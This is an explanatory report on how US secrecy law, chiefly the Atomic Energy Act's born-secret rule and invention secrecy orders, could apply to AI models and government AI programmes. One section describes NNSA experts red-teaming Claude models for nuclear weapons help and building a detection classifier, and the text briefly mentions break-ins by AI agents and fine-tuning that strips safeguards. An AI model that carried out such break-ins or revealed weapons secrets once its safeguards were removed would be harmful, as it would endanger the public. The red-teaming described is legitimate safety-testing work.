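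The 12 larger awards from that October round pay for work such as simulating a fusion device, extracting rare-earth elements and designing microchips for extreme conditions. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026) lists no frontier AI developer as leading any of the projects. A developer may still supply a team's model, but these awards fund scientific uses of AI and leave building general-purpose models to industry.

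### What a funded team agrees to

Funded work brings obligations. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) says that teams typically own their inventions and the government gets rights to use them. The detailed terms are in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026), which sets rules for laboratories that receive Genesis awards and for the companies and universities they bring in.

Before starting work, the partners normally have to sign a "Bridge Agreement", which uses the legal authority for CRADAs. The agreement allocates rights in the "AI Artifacts" that the project generates, which it defines broadly to include datasets, code, prompts, outputs and model weights.

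The government's rights in data depend on whether the research is open or proprietary. In an open project the government gets unlimited rights in any data the team delivers. In a proprietary one, the team can mark newly curated data and model data as protected, usually for up to five years, after which the government has unlimited rights in them. Separate protection covers trade secrets that a company developed with its own money before the project.

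One definition covers any model "created, used, or improved" under the agreement, which would include a commercial model that the team only used, while another covers only artifacts developed in the project. The narrower reading seems right, because the requirement to divide up rights applies to artifacts "generated" by the work, but a developer would be safer listing its existing models as excluded. It could also provide access to them through its own servers, since most of the government's rights apply to delivered data.

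The proprietary terms also restrict foreign access. For two years after the project ends, a participant needs the department's approval before sharing non-public results with an entity that has foreign ownership, interest or control. Read literally, this could cover even OpenAI, which has Japanese and Abu Dhabi investors. A separate ban on sharing with entities linked to China, Russia and other countries of concern has no end date. Both rules allow a free public licence, so the contract would let a team publish its model, though export law might still forbid it. The team would need approval to license the same model privately to a British company during the two years.

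The department reviews the foreign connections of named participants and can require someone to leave the project, with no right of appeal. It therefore has some control over which of a company's researchers work on a civilian project, but none over the company's other staff. A company can avoid all these terms by not taking part. If it joins and the department later ends the award, the restrictions on data still apply.

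### The classified part

NNSA head Brandon Williams told an Amazon Web Services conference in June 2026 that while Gil brought industry into scientific discovery, his own job was "to run the dark side of that", according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Just a week after Trump signed the order, NNSA (2025) asked AI developers, cloud companies and universities how it could build and use AI on classified systems. It wanted help preparing training data and improving models, and listed faster nuclear weapons development among its aims.

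The first known contract followed in January. NNSA gave Amazon Web Services $10 million for a "Genesis Demonstrator", an initial test of AI in a classified cloud, as part of a $30 million contract. The money came from the agency's weapons activities office, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*. Amazon had signed one of the December memoranda, but the contract made its Genesis work part of the weapons programme.

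In June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, also built with Amazon, for information up to Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes nuclear weapons secrets. It was the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation to process such data, and NNSA planned to run its first Genesis work there. Microsoft, another possible supplier, says its part in the mission includes cloud services accredited for data up to Secret.

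Cloud services make it much easier to bring in frontier models. With Venado, a laboratory had to install a model on one machine. In a shared classified cloud, NNSA could make an approved model available to its laboratories and weapons plants at once, and replace it when a better one came out. Williams said that the government "can no longer set the pace" in AI and that agencies would fall behind if they built their own separate systems.

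NNSA has announced one piece of hardware from this work, a flight test vehicle called Aires Tide that it unveiled in June (NNSA 2026). NNSA says it designed the vehicle faster and more cheaply with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI because there is no comparison with the same project done without it.

### New machines and federal land

The department is also adding supercomputers with many more AI chips. The table combines the plans announced in October 2025 with later updates.

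| Machine and laboratory | Accelerators | Builder and ownership | Planned date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle, with the laboratory | 2026 |
| Solstice, Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Nvidia and Oracle, under a public-private partnership | No firm date |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | AMD MI355X | AMD, with Oracle and Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE); Oak Ridge leases it | July 2026 |
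| Discovery, Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | HPE and AMD | Delivery in 2028 |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | HPE and Nvidia, for NNSA | 2027 |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | HPE and Nvidia, for NNSA | 2028 |

The Argonne and Oak Ridge machines are for science. The October plans assigned one Los Alamos system, Mission, to classified work and the other, Vision, to open research. NNSA (2026) confirmed in July 2026 that both Los Alamos systems would handle AI agents as well as traditional simulations. Bennet (2026) gives their separate completion dates in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

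The announcements generally leave out electrical power. Blackwell systems need about 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per accelerator, including their share of the servers and cooling, so Solstice would draw roughly 150 to 200 megawatts, and Equinox a tenth of that.

Oak Ridge leases the Lux computer and provides its space, power and cooling, Gina Tourassi of the laboratory told GovCIO for its article *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the same article that the government would no longer design or build the biggest machines itself. Leasing gets a laboratory new chips sooner. Officials can classify what government scientists produce on a leased computer, just as they can on one the government owns.

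A data centre on federal land reverses this arrangement, because the company rents from the government. In July 2025 the department chose four sites where private developers could build data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Leasing land there would not by itself give the government any rights to a model that a company trained in its own building. But the department could write security or access conditions into the lease, so a developer would have to check whether these gave officials control over its work as well as the site.

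### Could a laboratory train a frontier model?

No laboratory or developer appears to have announced training a frontier model on a laboratory machine. OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere and brought a finished copy to Los Alamos. Oak Ridge researchers ran a trillion-parameter model on their Frontier supercomputer in 2023, but only long enough to measure how efficiently the machine could train it.

Venado is too small to train a model like o3. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in three months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At 40% speed, Venado would need nearly eight months of uninterrupted work to train GPT-4, which was already years out of date when o3 arrived.

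El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer for classified weapons simulations, is much larger. With about 44,000 AMD accelerators and the same efficiency, it could perform around 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months, more than six times the GPT-4 estimate. Solstice could perform about 7 × 10²⁶, comparable to the largest training runs of 2025. Both estimates are generous because they assume that one project gets the whole machine and that the software runs well on it. Even so, the laboratories will soon have enough hardware to train a very capable model, although such a model may no longer be at the frontier by then.

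Besides hardware, a frontier model needs large teams to prepare data, run reinforcement learning and fix failures during training. A developer with bigger clusters of its own has little reason to move this work to a national laboratory and share a machine with the researchers there. The Department of Energy's plans are more modest. It intends to train models with up to a trillion parameters for science and engineering. A trillion-parameter model is very large, but size alone does not put it at the frontier.

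The weapons laboratories have good reason to train models because they hold data no commercial developer can see. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said that commercial language models "often fall short" on the National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) questions, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. NNSA's Si Hammond said the agency would need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified datasets.

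The three laboratories have built a prototype that uses federated learning, a way to train one model on data held in several places. Each laboratory trains its copy of the model on its own data, which never leaves the laboratory, and sends the updated weights to the others. The software averages the three sets of weights, and each laboratory starts the next round from the result. The team also showed that its training software runs well on El Capitan.

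Federated learning reduces how much data the laboratories have to move, but it does not solve the classification problem. Model weights can reveal some of the data they were trained on, so sending weights from Livermore to Sandia may also disclose some of Livermore's classified information. Before the laboratories could share weights, they needed a memorandum of understanding that set rules for transferring them. If one laboratory used more sensitive data than the others, a cautious security officer would protect the combined model at the level required for that laboratory's data.

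How the training was done would determine what became secret. If a developer paid full price to train a model on Solstice and used only its own unclassified data, the agreement would leave the results with the developer, and the weights should stay outside Executive Order 13526. The government would own or lease the machine, but an official would have only a weak argument that this put the model under government control. The developer should still settle the point in writing first. If laboratory staff helped invent the training method, the government would have a stronger claim to the method than to the rest of the model.

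NNSA is more likely to train a finished model further on classified data than to build one from scratch, because further training takes far less computing. It could then classify the new version but not the original, as with any variant built for an agency. NNSA could train an open model such as Llama this way without asking the developer. For a closed model, it would first need to get the weights and permission to alter them, so the developer could refuse.

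## Nuclear secrecy law applied to AI models

The Atomic Energy Act controls information about nuclear weapons and nuclear fuel wherever it comes from, even from a company that has never dealt with the government. An AI developer therefore cannot avoid the act by declining to supply its models to weapons laboratories. Congress wrote the secrecy rules in 1946 and revised them in 1954, and no court appears to have applied them to an AI model.

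### Born secret

Restricted Data means "all data concerning" any of three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material to produce energy.

Information stops being Restricted Data only when the government declassifies it or removes it from the category. The definition applies no matter who worked the information out or who paid for the work, and no official has to decide to classify it. According to Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, nuclear information is therefore "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it exists. A physicist working alone without a clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to keep her own notes. The act forbids her to pass the discovery on to people without authorisation, but it does not forbid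 her to make it.

An early draft of the 1946 act was narrower, restricting technical information but leaving basic science free, but legislators couldn't draw the line between the two. Congress relaxed the rules in the 1954 act because companies needed information to build reactors. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, officials must keep reviewing Restricted Data and declassify whatever they can publish without "undue risk".

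Under a 1998 rule that Quist describes, the Energy Department can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides so personally and in writing. The Secretary first did this in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. The rule is hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes such information secret without any decision. A court might well follow the statute over the rule, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that a developer should have recognised a nuclear secret before the Secretary did.

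### The offences

Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to communicate or acquire Restricted Data with certain states of mind. A separate provision of the Code covers people who have worked with the government.

| Section | Who can commit it | Act | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2274(a) | Anyone | Communicating the data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison, $100,000 fine |
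| 2274(b) | Anyone | Communicating the data | Reason to believe someone will use it to do either | Ten years in prison, $50,000 fine |
| 2275 | Anyone | Acquiring the data | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life in prison, $100,000 fine |
| 2277 | Current and former government staff, contractors, licensees and their employees | Knowingly communicating the data to an unauthorised person | Knowledge, or reason to believe, that the data is restricted and the recipient unauthorised | $12,500 fine |

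A private person who shares Restricted Data without reason to expect harm commits none of these offences. Section 2277, however, covers contractors of any federal agency and does not require expected harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all sold to federal agencies, so it probably applies to them and their staff, though the fine would be small for companies of their size.

The power to seek an injunction matters more. Under section 2280 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, the Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who "is about to" violate the Atomic Energy Act. Being able to act before a violation suits AI fairly well, because a court order is of little use once a model's weights are public.

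### The Progressive case

The government has rarely needed to go to court to restrict private nuclear research and publishing. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they did. Quist found only one case in which the government sued a private party that refused to comply.

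That party was *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the technical accuracy of "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued the next day, 8 March 1979.

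The magazine argued that Morland had only collected what any diligent reader could find. It also argued that a peacetime ban on publication, based on conjecture about harm, violated the First Amendment. American courts presume such bans, called "prior restraints", to be unconstitutional. Morland and his editor thought the article would show citizens how little protection secrecy gave them.

The government answered that some of the information in the article had never been published. It also argued more broadly that facts from public sources can become restricted when someone combines them in a way that reveals something new. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, testified for the government that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the design Morland described.

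Judge Robert Warren sided with the government. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let newspapers publish. Those papers were about past events, the government had shown little beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute forbade publishing them. Warren's main reason was the "disparity of risk". Wrongly banning the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a court could later correct that mistake, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

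Judge Warren offered both sides mediation before a panel of scientists, media representatives and a lawyer. Papers Past's *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reports that his last-minute appeal for a voluntary solution failed, so he issued a preliminary injunction. Other publishers then printed essentially the same information, and the government dropped the lawsuit. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal without ruling on the merits. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

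Parker (2009, *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*) thinks the *Progressive* opinion still serves as a precedent for later classification decisions. The opinion can persuade other judges, but it doesn't bind them because it is a preliminary ruling by one district court. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

### Four ways a model could hold a nuclear secret

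A developer's web crawler might pick up a stolen report on a warhead component and add it to a model's training data. The weapons laboratory created the data in the report, and the thief communicated it. The report remains classified despite the leak, but the developer has not committed the acquisition offence because it acquired the report without intent to injure the country.

If the trained model can repeat the report's key passages, its weights contain a copy of them in another form. The weights could then be Restricted Data themselves, because section 2274 covers information "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. That argument is much weaker if nobody can recover any of the report from the model. If the developer let the public keep querying the model after learning of the problem, it could no longer plead ignorance of what the model might reveal.

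If a model trained only on textbooks and open papers works out a feature of warheads that is still secret, its output fits the legal definition of Restricted Data, which does not require a human author or a secret source. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, came close to this without AI when he designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his work, according to *AI “Born Secret”?*, an analysis by Zhang and Henderson from Princeton University.

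The model's weights are harder to call Restricted Data in this case, because the act covers data, not the ability to derive it. The government could classify Phillips's paper, but not his ability to work out what was in it. The distinction weakens if a short question reliably produces the same secret design, because it is then difficult to tell whether the model is deriving the design or has in effect stored it.

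If a student asks a chatbot about nuclear implosion and the answer includes a correct secret detail, a court would probably treat the company that runs the service as the one communicating it, because the model can't commit a crime. The student commits no offence by reading the answer unless he wanted it in order to injure the United States or help another country. Posting it online could be an offence if he had reason to believe that someone would use it for either purpose. He may not know that the detail is correct, and officials can't easily tell him, because confirming it would reveal the secret. His question doesn't change the model's weights, but the answer is evidence of what they contain.

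The company's liability depends mainly on whether it had "reason to believe" that the answer would do harm. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren largely assumed *The Progressive* had such reason once he had found the article dangerous. They suggest that a court could assume the same of a developer, especially one that, like Anthropic, had publicly warned of nuclear risks from its models.

The facts of the case give developers a better defence than that. Energy Department officials had told the magazine's editors, by telephone and then in person, that the article contained Restricted Data and that publishing it would help other countries. A developer with no such notice is in a different position, and a general warning that future models might be dangerous does not show that the developer knew anything about a particular answer. Treating the warning as proof of knowledge would also punish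 the companies most open about risk.

**Weights that could reveal a secret.** A developer might plan to publish a model's weights, and government testers might find that a few hours of further training make the model reveal a warhead design. Whoever put the design into the model created the data, and the developer would communicate it by publishing the weights. Zhang and Henderson think open weights might be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear information from them. If the developer keeps the weights private and can stop the model from revealing secrets, they think perhaps only the outputs would be born secret.

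That policy is sensible, but the act only partly supports it. A filter can prevent the developer from communicating a secret, but it doesn't remove the secret from the weights. If the weights contain the design, they could be Restricted Data even on the company's own servers, and engineers without the right clearance should not have access to them. The company could hardly run a commercial service under that restriction. Officials would therefore have good reason to avoid finding that the weights are Restricted Data and to ask the developer to retrain the model or remove the material, as the commission once asked the magazine publishing Bethe's article to cut a few sentences.

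### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

A developer can't easily check for these problems alone, because it can't compare its model's answers with designs its staff aren't allowed to see. NNSA, which runs the weapons laboratories, can make that comparison. It began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Its experts tried to get the models to help with misuse such as developing weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether either model revealed anything secret.

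The partnership then produced a classifier, a second AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It should flag a question about how to shape a plutonium core, but not a student's question about how a reactor is cooled. NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators, and the partners tested the classifier on more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The prompts were artificial, to protect real users' privacy, and NNSA checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly.

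Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. If that figure comes from the 300 or so prompts, the classifier got about a dozen wrong. One accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors were missed dangers and how many were false alarms, and the difference matters in real use. For example, if one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 400 false alarms for each real danger. Human reviewers could still find the flags useful, but automatically banning flagged users would be unfair.

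Anthropic had already deployed the classifier on Claude conversations when Axios reported on it in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* in August 2025. The company said the classifier worked well on early real traffic but gave no figure. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic also promised to share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it.

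The arrangement is voluntary, but it can affect a developer's legal position. If NNSA testers told a company that its model revealed a weapon secret, the company would have the kind of notice that *The Progressive* had. The classifier reduces the company's legal risk by making it less likely to communicate a secret. It offers no protection for published weights, because anyone can run them without the classifier.

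### Whether federal law displaces state law

Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act could override state AI laws that deal with nuclear information. Under a doctrine called field pre-emption, federal law sometimes leaves states no room to legislate on a subject. Their example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. It would have made developers liable for mass casualties from nuclear weapons that their models helped to create. They think the federal government may have exclusive authority over this information because the act already restricts it and, in their reading, has no "savings clause" to preserve other laws.

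Section 2279 of the act is close to a savings clause. It provides that the act's main secrecy offences "shall not exclude the applicable provisions of any other laws". This weakens the claim of pre-emption but does not settle the question, because Congress may have been thinking only of other federal laws, such as the Espionage Act. The Supreme Court has also read nuclear pre-emption fairly narrowly. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), it held that federal control of nuclear safety did not bar damages under state law for plutonium contamination.

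A state would most clearly conflict with federal nuclear secrecy law if it ordered a developer to publish test results that contained Restricted Data. Developers can write the general plans for managing catastrophic risk required by a law like California's SB 53 without including nuclear secrets. Even if a challenge to SB 53 on secrecy grounds succeeded, its biological, chemical and cyber provisions would remain in force.

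Whether or not the pre-emption argument holds, Zhang and Henderson want the federal government to publish thresholds for when a model raises nuclear-secrecy questions, along with guidance on how to test for them. Large developers can call officials privately, but a start-up about to publish its weights may not know whom to ask. Zhang and Henderson would give priority to open models and to systems that can use outside tools to do research on their own.

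### Proposals for a born-secret rule for AI

The existing act covers only nuclear information, so a new method for training models is not Restricted Data, however dangerous the resulting model might be. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether Congress could use the act as a pattern for classifying AI research. Mark is at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with dangers from advanced AI. Mark and Scher consider classification a sound policy, though they don't argue that it should come first.

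The case for secrecy has some historical support. In 1940 physicists in America voluntarily withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Withholding the American result may have delayed them considerably. A company that discovered a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model might similarly delay others by keeping the method secret, if no one else knew it.

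Congress would have to create a similar secrecy rule for AI research, because a president could not extend the nuclear rule by executive order alone. Mark and Scher find no existing law that lets an agency classify AI research in general. They also point out that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

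The First Amendment would be the next obstacle. A court order that stopped a researcher from publishing a paper would be a prior restraint, and after the Pentagon Papers case the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Warren could rely on what everyone knew about hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher concede that there was no comparable demonstration of AI's dangers when they wrote. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 give the government more evidence, but they were far less harmful than a thermonuclear war would be.

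Mark and Scher think that model weights get less protection as speech than research does, because weights are instructions to a machine, while engineers write and discuss training algorithms as a form of communication. If courts agree, the government could restrict the release of a dangerous model more easily than a paper explaining how to build one. It could require a license to release the model, under a law with the usual deadlines and appeals. Licensing seems a better use of the government's limited legal authority than a secrecy rule for a whole science.

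de La Bruyère (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, also takes the nuclear programme as a model for AI but draws a different lesson from it. She credits the 1954 act with allowing private companies to commercialise nuclear technology under central federal oversight. Her argument does not depend on secrecy, and the 1954 changes she praises came with looser controls on information.

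The practical objection to a born-secret rule is that AI knowledge is already widely held. Researchers have published the basic methods for years, and engineers at many companies in several countries know more than the papers contain. An American secrecy law would not bind most foreign developers, and it could not remove knowledge people already have. Mark and Scher accept that enforcement would be extremely difficult. The need for scarce materials reinforced nuclear secrecy, because a person who learns how a bomb works still needs plutonium or enriched uranium to build one. Someone who learns a better training method needs computing power, which is expensive at the frontier but widely sold, and the amount needed for a given result keeps falling.

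A legal definition would also be hard to write. Congress could not separate basic nuclear science from weapons technology in 1946, and basic science and weapons technology are even closer in AI, where the same improvement may help a model write malware and summarise medical records. Under a definition as broad as "all data concerning" powerful models, ordinary engineers would create secrets every day, often without knowing it. Such a definition would also stop safety researchers from warning other companies about a dangerous fault.

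A narrower law could cover specific recent findings that only a few people know, such as a method for removing a model's safeguards against weapons questions. An official would have to identify each finding, as under the Energy Department's 1998 rule for private nuclear work, so the law would no longer be a born-secret rule. Zhang and Henderson question whether restricting information is the right approach at all. They suggest that if ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments may do better to concentrate on later steps, such as obtaining plutonium for a bomb.

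## Secrecy orders on inventions and the cryptography controls of the 1970s

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every technology, including AI, but officials can normally use it only after someone applies for a patent, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information from the moment someone works it out. A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights for a limited time in return for publishing how the invention works. If defence officials think publication would harm national security, the government can withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. It can do this even to applicants who have never had a government contract or seen anything classified.

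### From application to order

The Patent and Trademark Office screens every application for sensitive technology. In fiscal year 1979 it received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 of them to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Of those 243 applications, 200 already carried classification markings when they arrived, so most of the applicants expected secrecy. Screening is still a small part of the office's work, involving "only a few dozen" of about 10,000 employees, according to a former Commissioner for Patents quoted in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

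Examiners work from lists of sensitive technologies that the defence agencies give them. The current list is secret. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) points out that a 1971 list, which the government later released, included solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. An inventor therefore can't easily tell in advance whether an application is at risk of a secrecy order.

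The legal test for a secrecy order depends on whether the government has a "property interest" in the invention. If it does, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires only that the agency concerned believe publication "might" be detrimental to national security. If it doesn't, the Commissioner for Patents shows the application to defence agencies, and one of them must conclude that publication "would" be detrimental. In both cases, the Commissioner must issue the order if the agency requests it.

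It is unclear whether a non-exclusive licence counts as a property interest. A lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission raised the question with Congress in 1951, and the House committee found it still unanswered in 1980. The answer could matter to an AI developer that invents something in a joint project with a national laboratory, because the government usually gets a licence to such inventions. If that licence counts as a property interest, the lower standard might apply.

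The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes the three types of secrecy order the office issues. The first lets the applicant use the invention fairly widely and file in certain foreign countries, but controls disclosures that would amount to illegal exports. The second applies the ordinary rules for classified information. The third is a general order for everything else. If a developer tried to patent a method for training models to find software flaws, the first type would probably let it keep using the method with its American staff, but it would have to be careful about what it disclosed to its foreign engineers. Under a strict general order, it might need a permit before explaining the method to anyone who didn't already know it, including a new employee.

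An applicant who deliberately breaks a secrecy order risks two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and can lose the patent and any claim to compensation. Withdrawing the application doesn't end the order, which covers the subject matter and stays in force until an agency lifts it or lets it lapse. The applicant can petition the Patent Office to lift the order, but the defence agency decides the petition. If it refuses, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Only three appeals reached the Secretary between 1958 and 1980, and in each case the order ended before the Secretary ruled.

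Each order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it indefinitely by finding that the national interest still requires secrecy. Orders need no renewal during a war or a declared national emergency. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, and because of it some orders ran without review until March 1979. The agencies then had to review them all and renewed 3,300.

Applicants under a secrecy order can claim compensation once the Patent Office finds that it would otherwise grant the patent. If the applicant and the agency that requested the order can't agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for more. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, while the military's patent board had requested more than 41,000 orders since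 1940. Defence agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government didn't use the invention.

Even a short secrecy order can lose an inventor a potential backer. David Pelton Moore, an inventor and patent attorney, hoped that the United Mine Workers would finance production of his rubber-based explosive. He was under a secrecy order for about a year from March 1956, and he testified that the order ended the union's interest completely.

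### How many orders there are

*Invention Secrecy Activity*, Steven Aftergood's compilation of Patent Office counts, runs through fiscal year 2024. The 2025 figures come from two weaker sources, a video transcript titled *Your patent sucks* and the web page *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which has evidently been updated since its stated date. Starting from the 2024 total, the 2025 figures add up exactly.

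| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New | Rescinded | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 (less certain) | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

IPWatchdog's figure of about 50 new orders a year fits 2020 but is far too low for 2023 or 2024. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the 356 orders in 2024. The NSA requested two, after none in the previous four years.

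Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new secrecy orders from 2020 to 2024, or about 11%. They had received 53 in 2007 alone, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Up Slightly* (2007). This category excludes government employees and contractors, so a frontier developer with defence contracts might not appear in it. The counts don't separate orders by technology, so they can't show whether any concern AI.

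Few of these inventions seem to see much commercial use once released. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any invention released in 2018 had since received a patent, the Patent Office had no record of one (*Invention Secrecy 2018*, 2018).

### The NSA and the cryptographers

The best-known secrecy orders concerned cryptography, the science of codes. Governments had done most of the serious work in this field, and the NSA had two reasons to want it to stay that way. Foreign governments that learned better methods would be harder to spy on, and published research might reveal principles that American codes relied on. But in the 1970s, university researchers began to make major discoveries.

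In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium that included papers on new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member, wrote to warn that presenting them could expose the authors and the IEEE to prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act. Meyer gave only his home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) identifies him as an NSA employee. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the work at risk included research by Martin Hellman's group at Stanford on public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key.

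The IEEE went ahead with the conference. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers to make sure the universities would defend the presenters in court, and the government took no action. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative. His reading of the law had some basis, because the State Department's munitions rules covered encryption devices and related technical data, and a researcher could not easily tell whether a conference talk counted as an export.

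That April two NSA officials had also visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's academic research. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The foundation had already looked into this and been told that no such directive covered research.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device with help from an NSF grant, and a university foundation applied for a patent in October 1977. On 21 April 1978 he received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested. It didn't state what the danger was or how long the secrecy would last. Davida first heard of the order by telephone, while students in his office listened. He had to name the people who had seen his work, though his department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it.

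The university's chancellor complained to the NSF, newspapers reported the story, and by mid-June the order had been lifted. The patent foundation never used the formal procedure. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), Bremer credited the university administration's contacts with getting the order lifted.

At about the same time, the NSA obtained an order against Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, who had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. NSA staff disagreed about whether the device was a threat. Their director, Admiral Bobby Inman, decided to "err on the side of national security", according to an internal NSA history quoted in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021).

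The inventors took their story to *Science*, and Senator Warren Magnuson requested a hearing for them, which they never got. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the NSA instead announced that the dangers were "less severe than originally perceived". The order ended on 11 October 1978, nine days before the inventors would have lost the right to rely on their American filing date when applying for patents abroad.

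Inman told Congress that the law was sound but that the government had applied it carelessly. In Davida's case, he said, a mid-level employee had tried to enforce a limit that researchers had already passed. Inman set up a board of senior NSA staff to approve any future request, and the agency cut its secrecy orders to seven, six of them on inventions from the 1930s. He also pointed out that Davida would have faced no order if he had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent. That is a fair description of the law, and it shows how poorly the law suited the NSA's purpose, since the agency could not use it to stop researchers from publishing the same ideas.

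### What the House committee found

The House Committee on Government Operations studied these cases along with nuclear secrecy and reported in December 1980 that Congress had never worked out why inventions should be secret in peacetime. Congress had passed the 1951 act during the Korean War and let the old orders stay in force under Truman's emergency declaration. No court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified or whether the act was compatible with the First Amendment.

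The committee thought the system was heavily weighted against inventors outside the defence world. They could publish and give up ownership of their idea, or apply for a patent and risk losing control of it. The committee also criticised the Patent Office for giving the NSA too much benefit of the doubt. On cryptography, it found no law that gave the NSA authority over public research and no evidence that privately developed ideas were "born classified".

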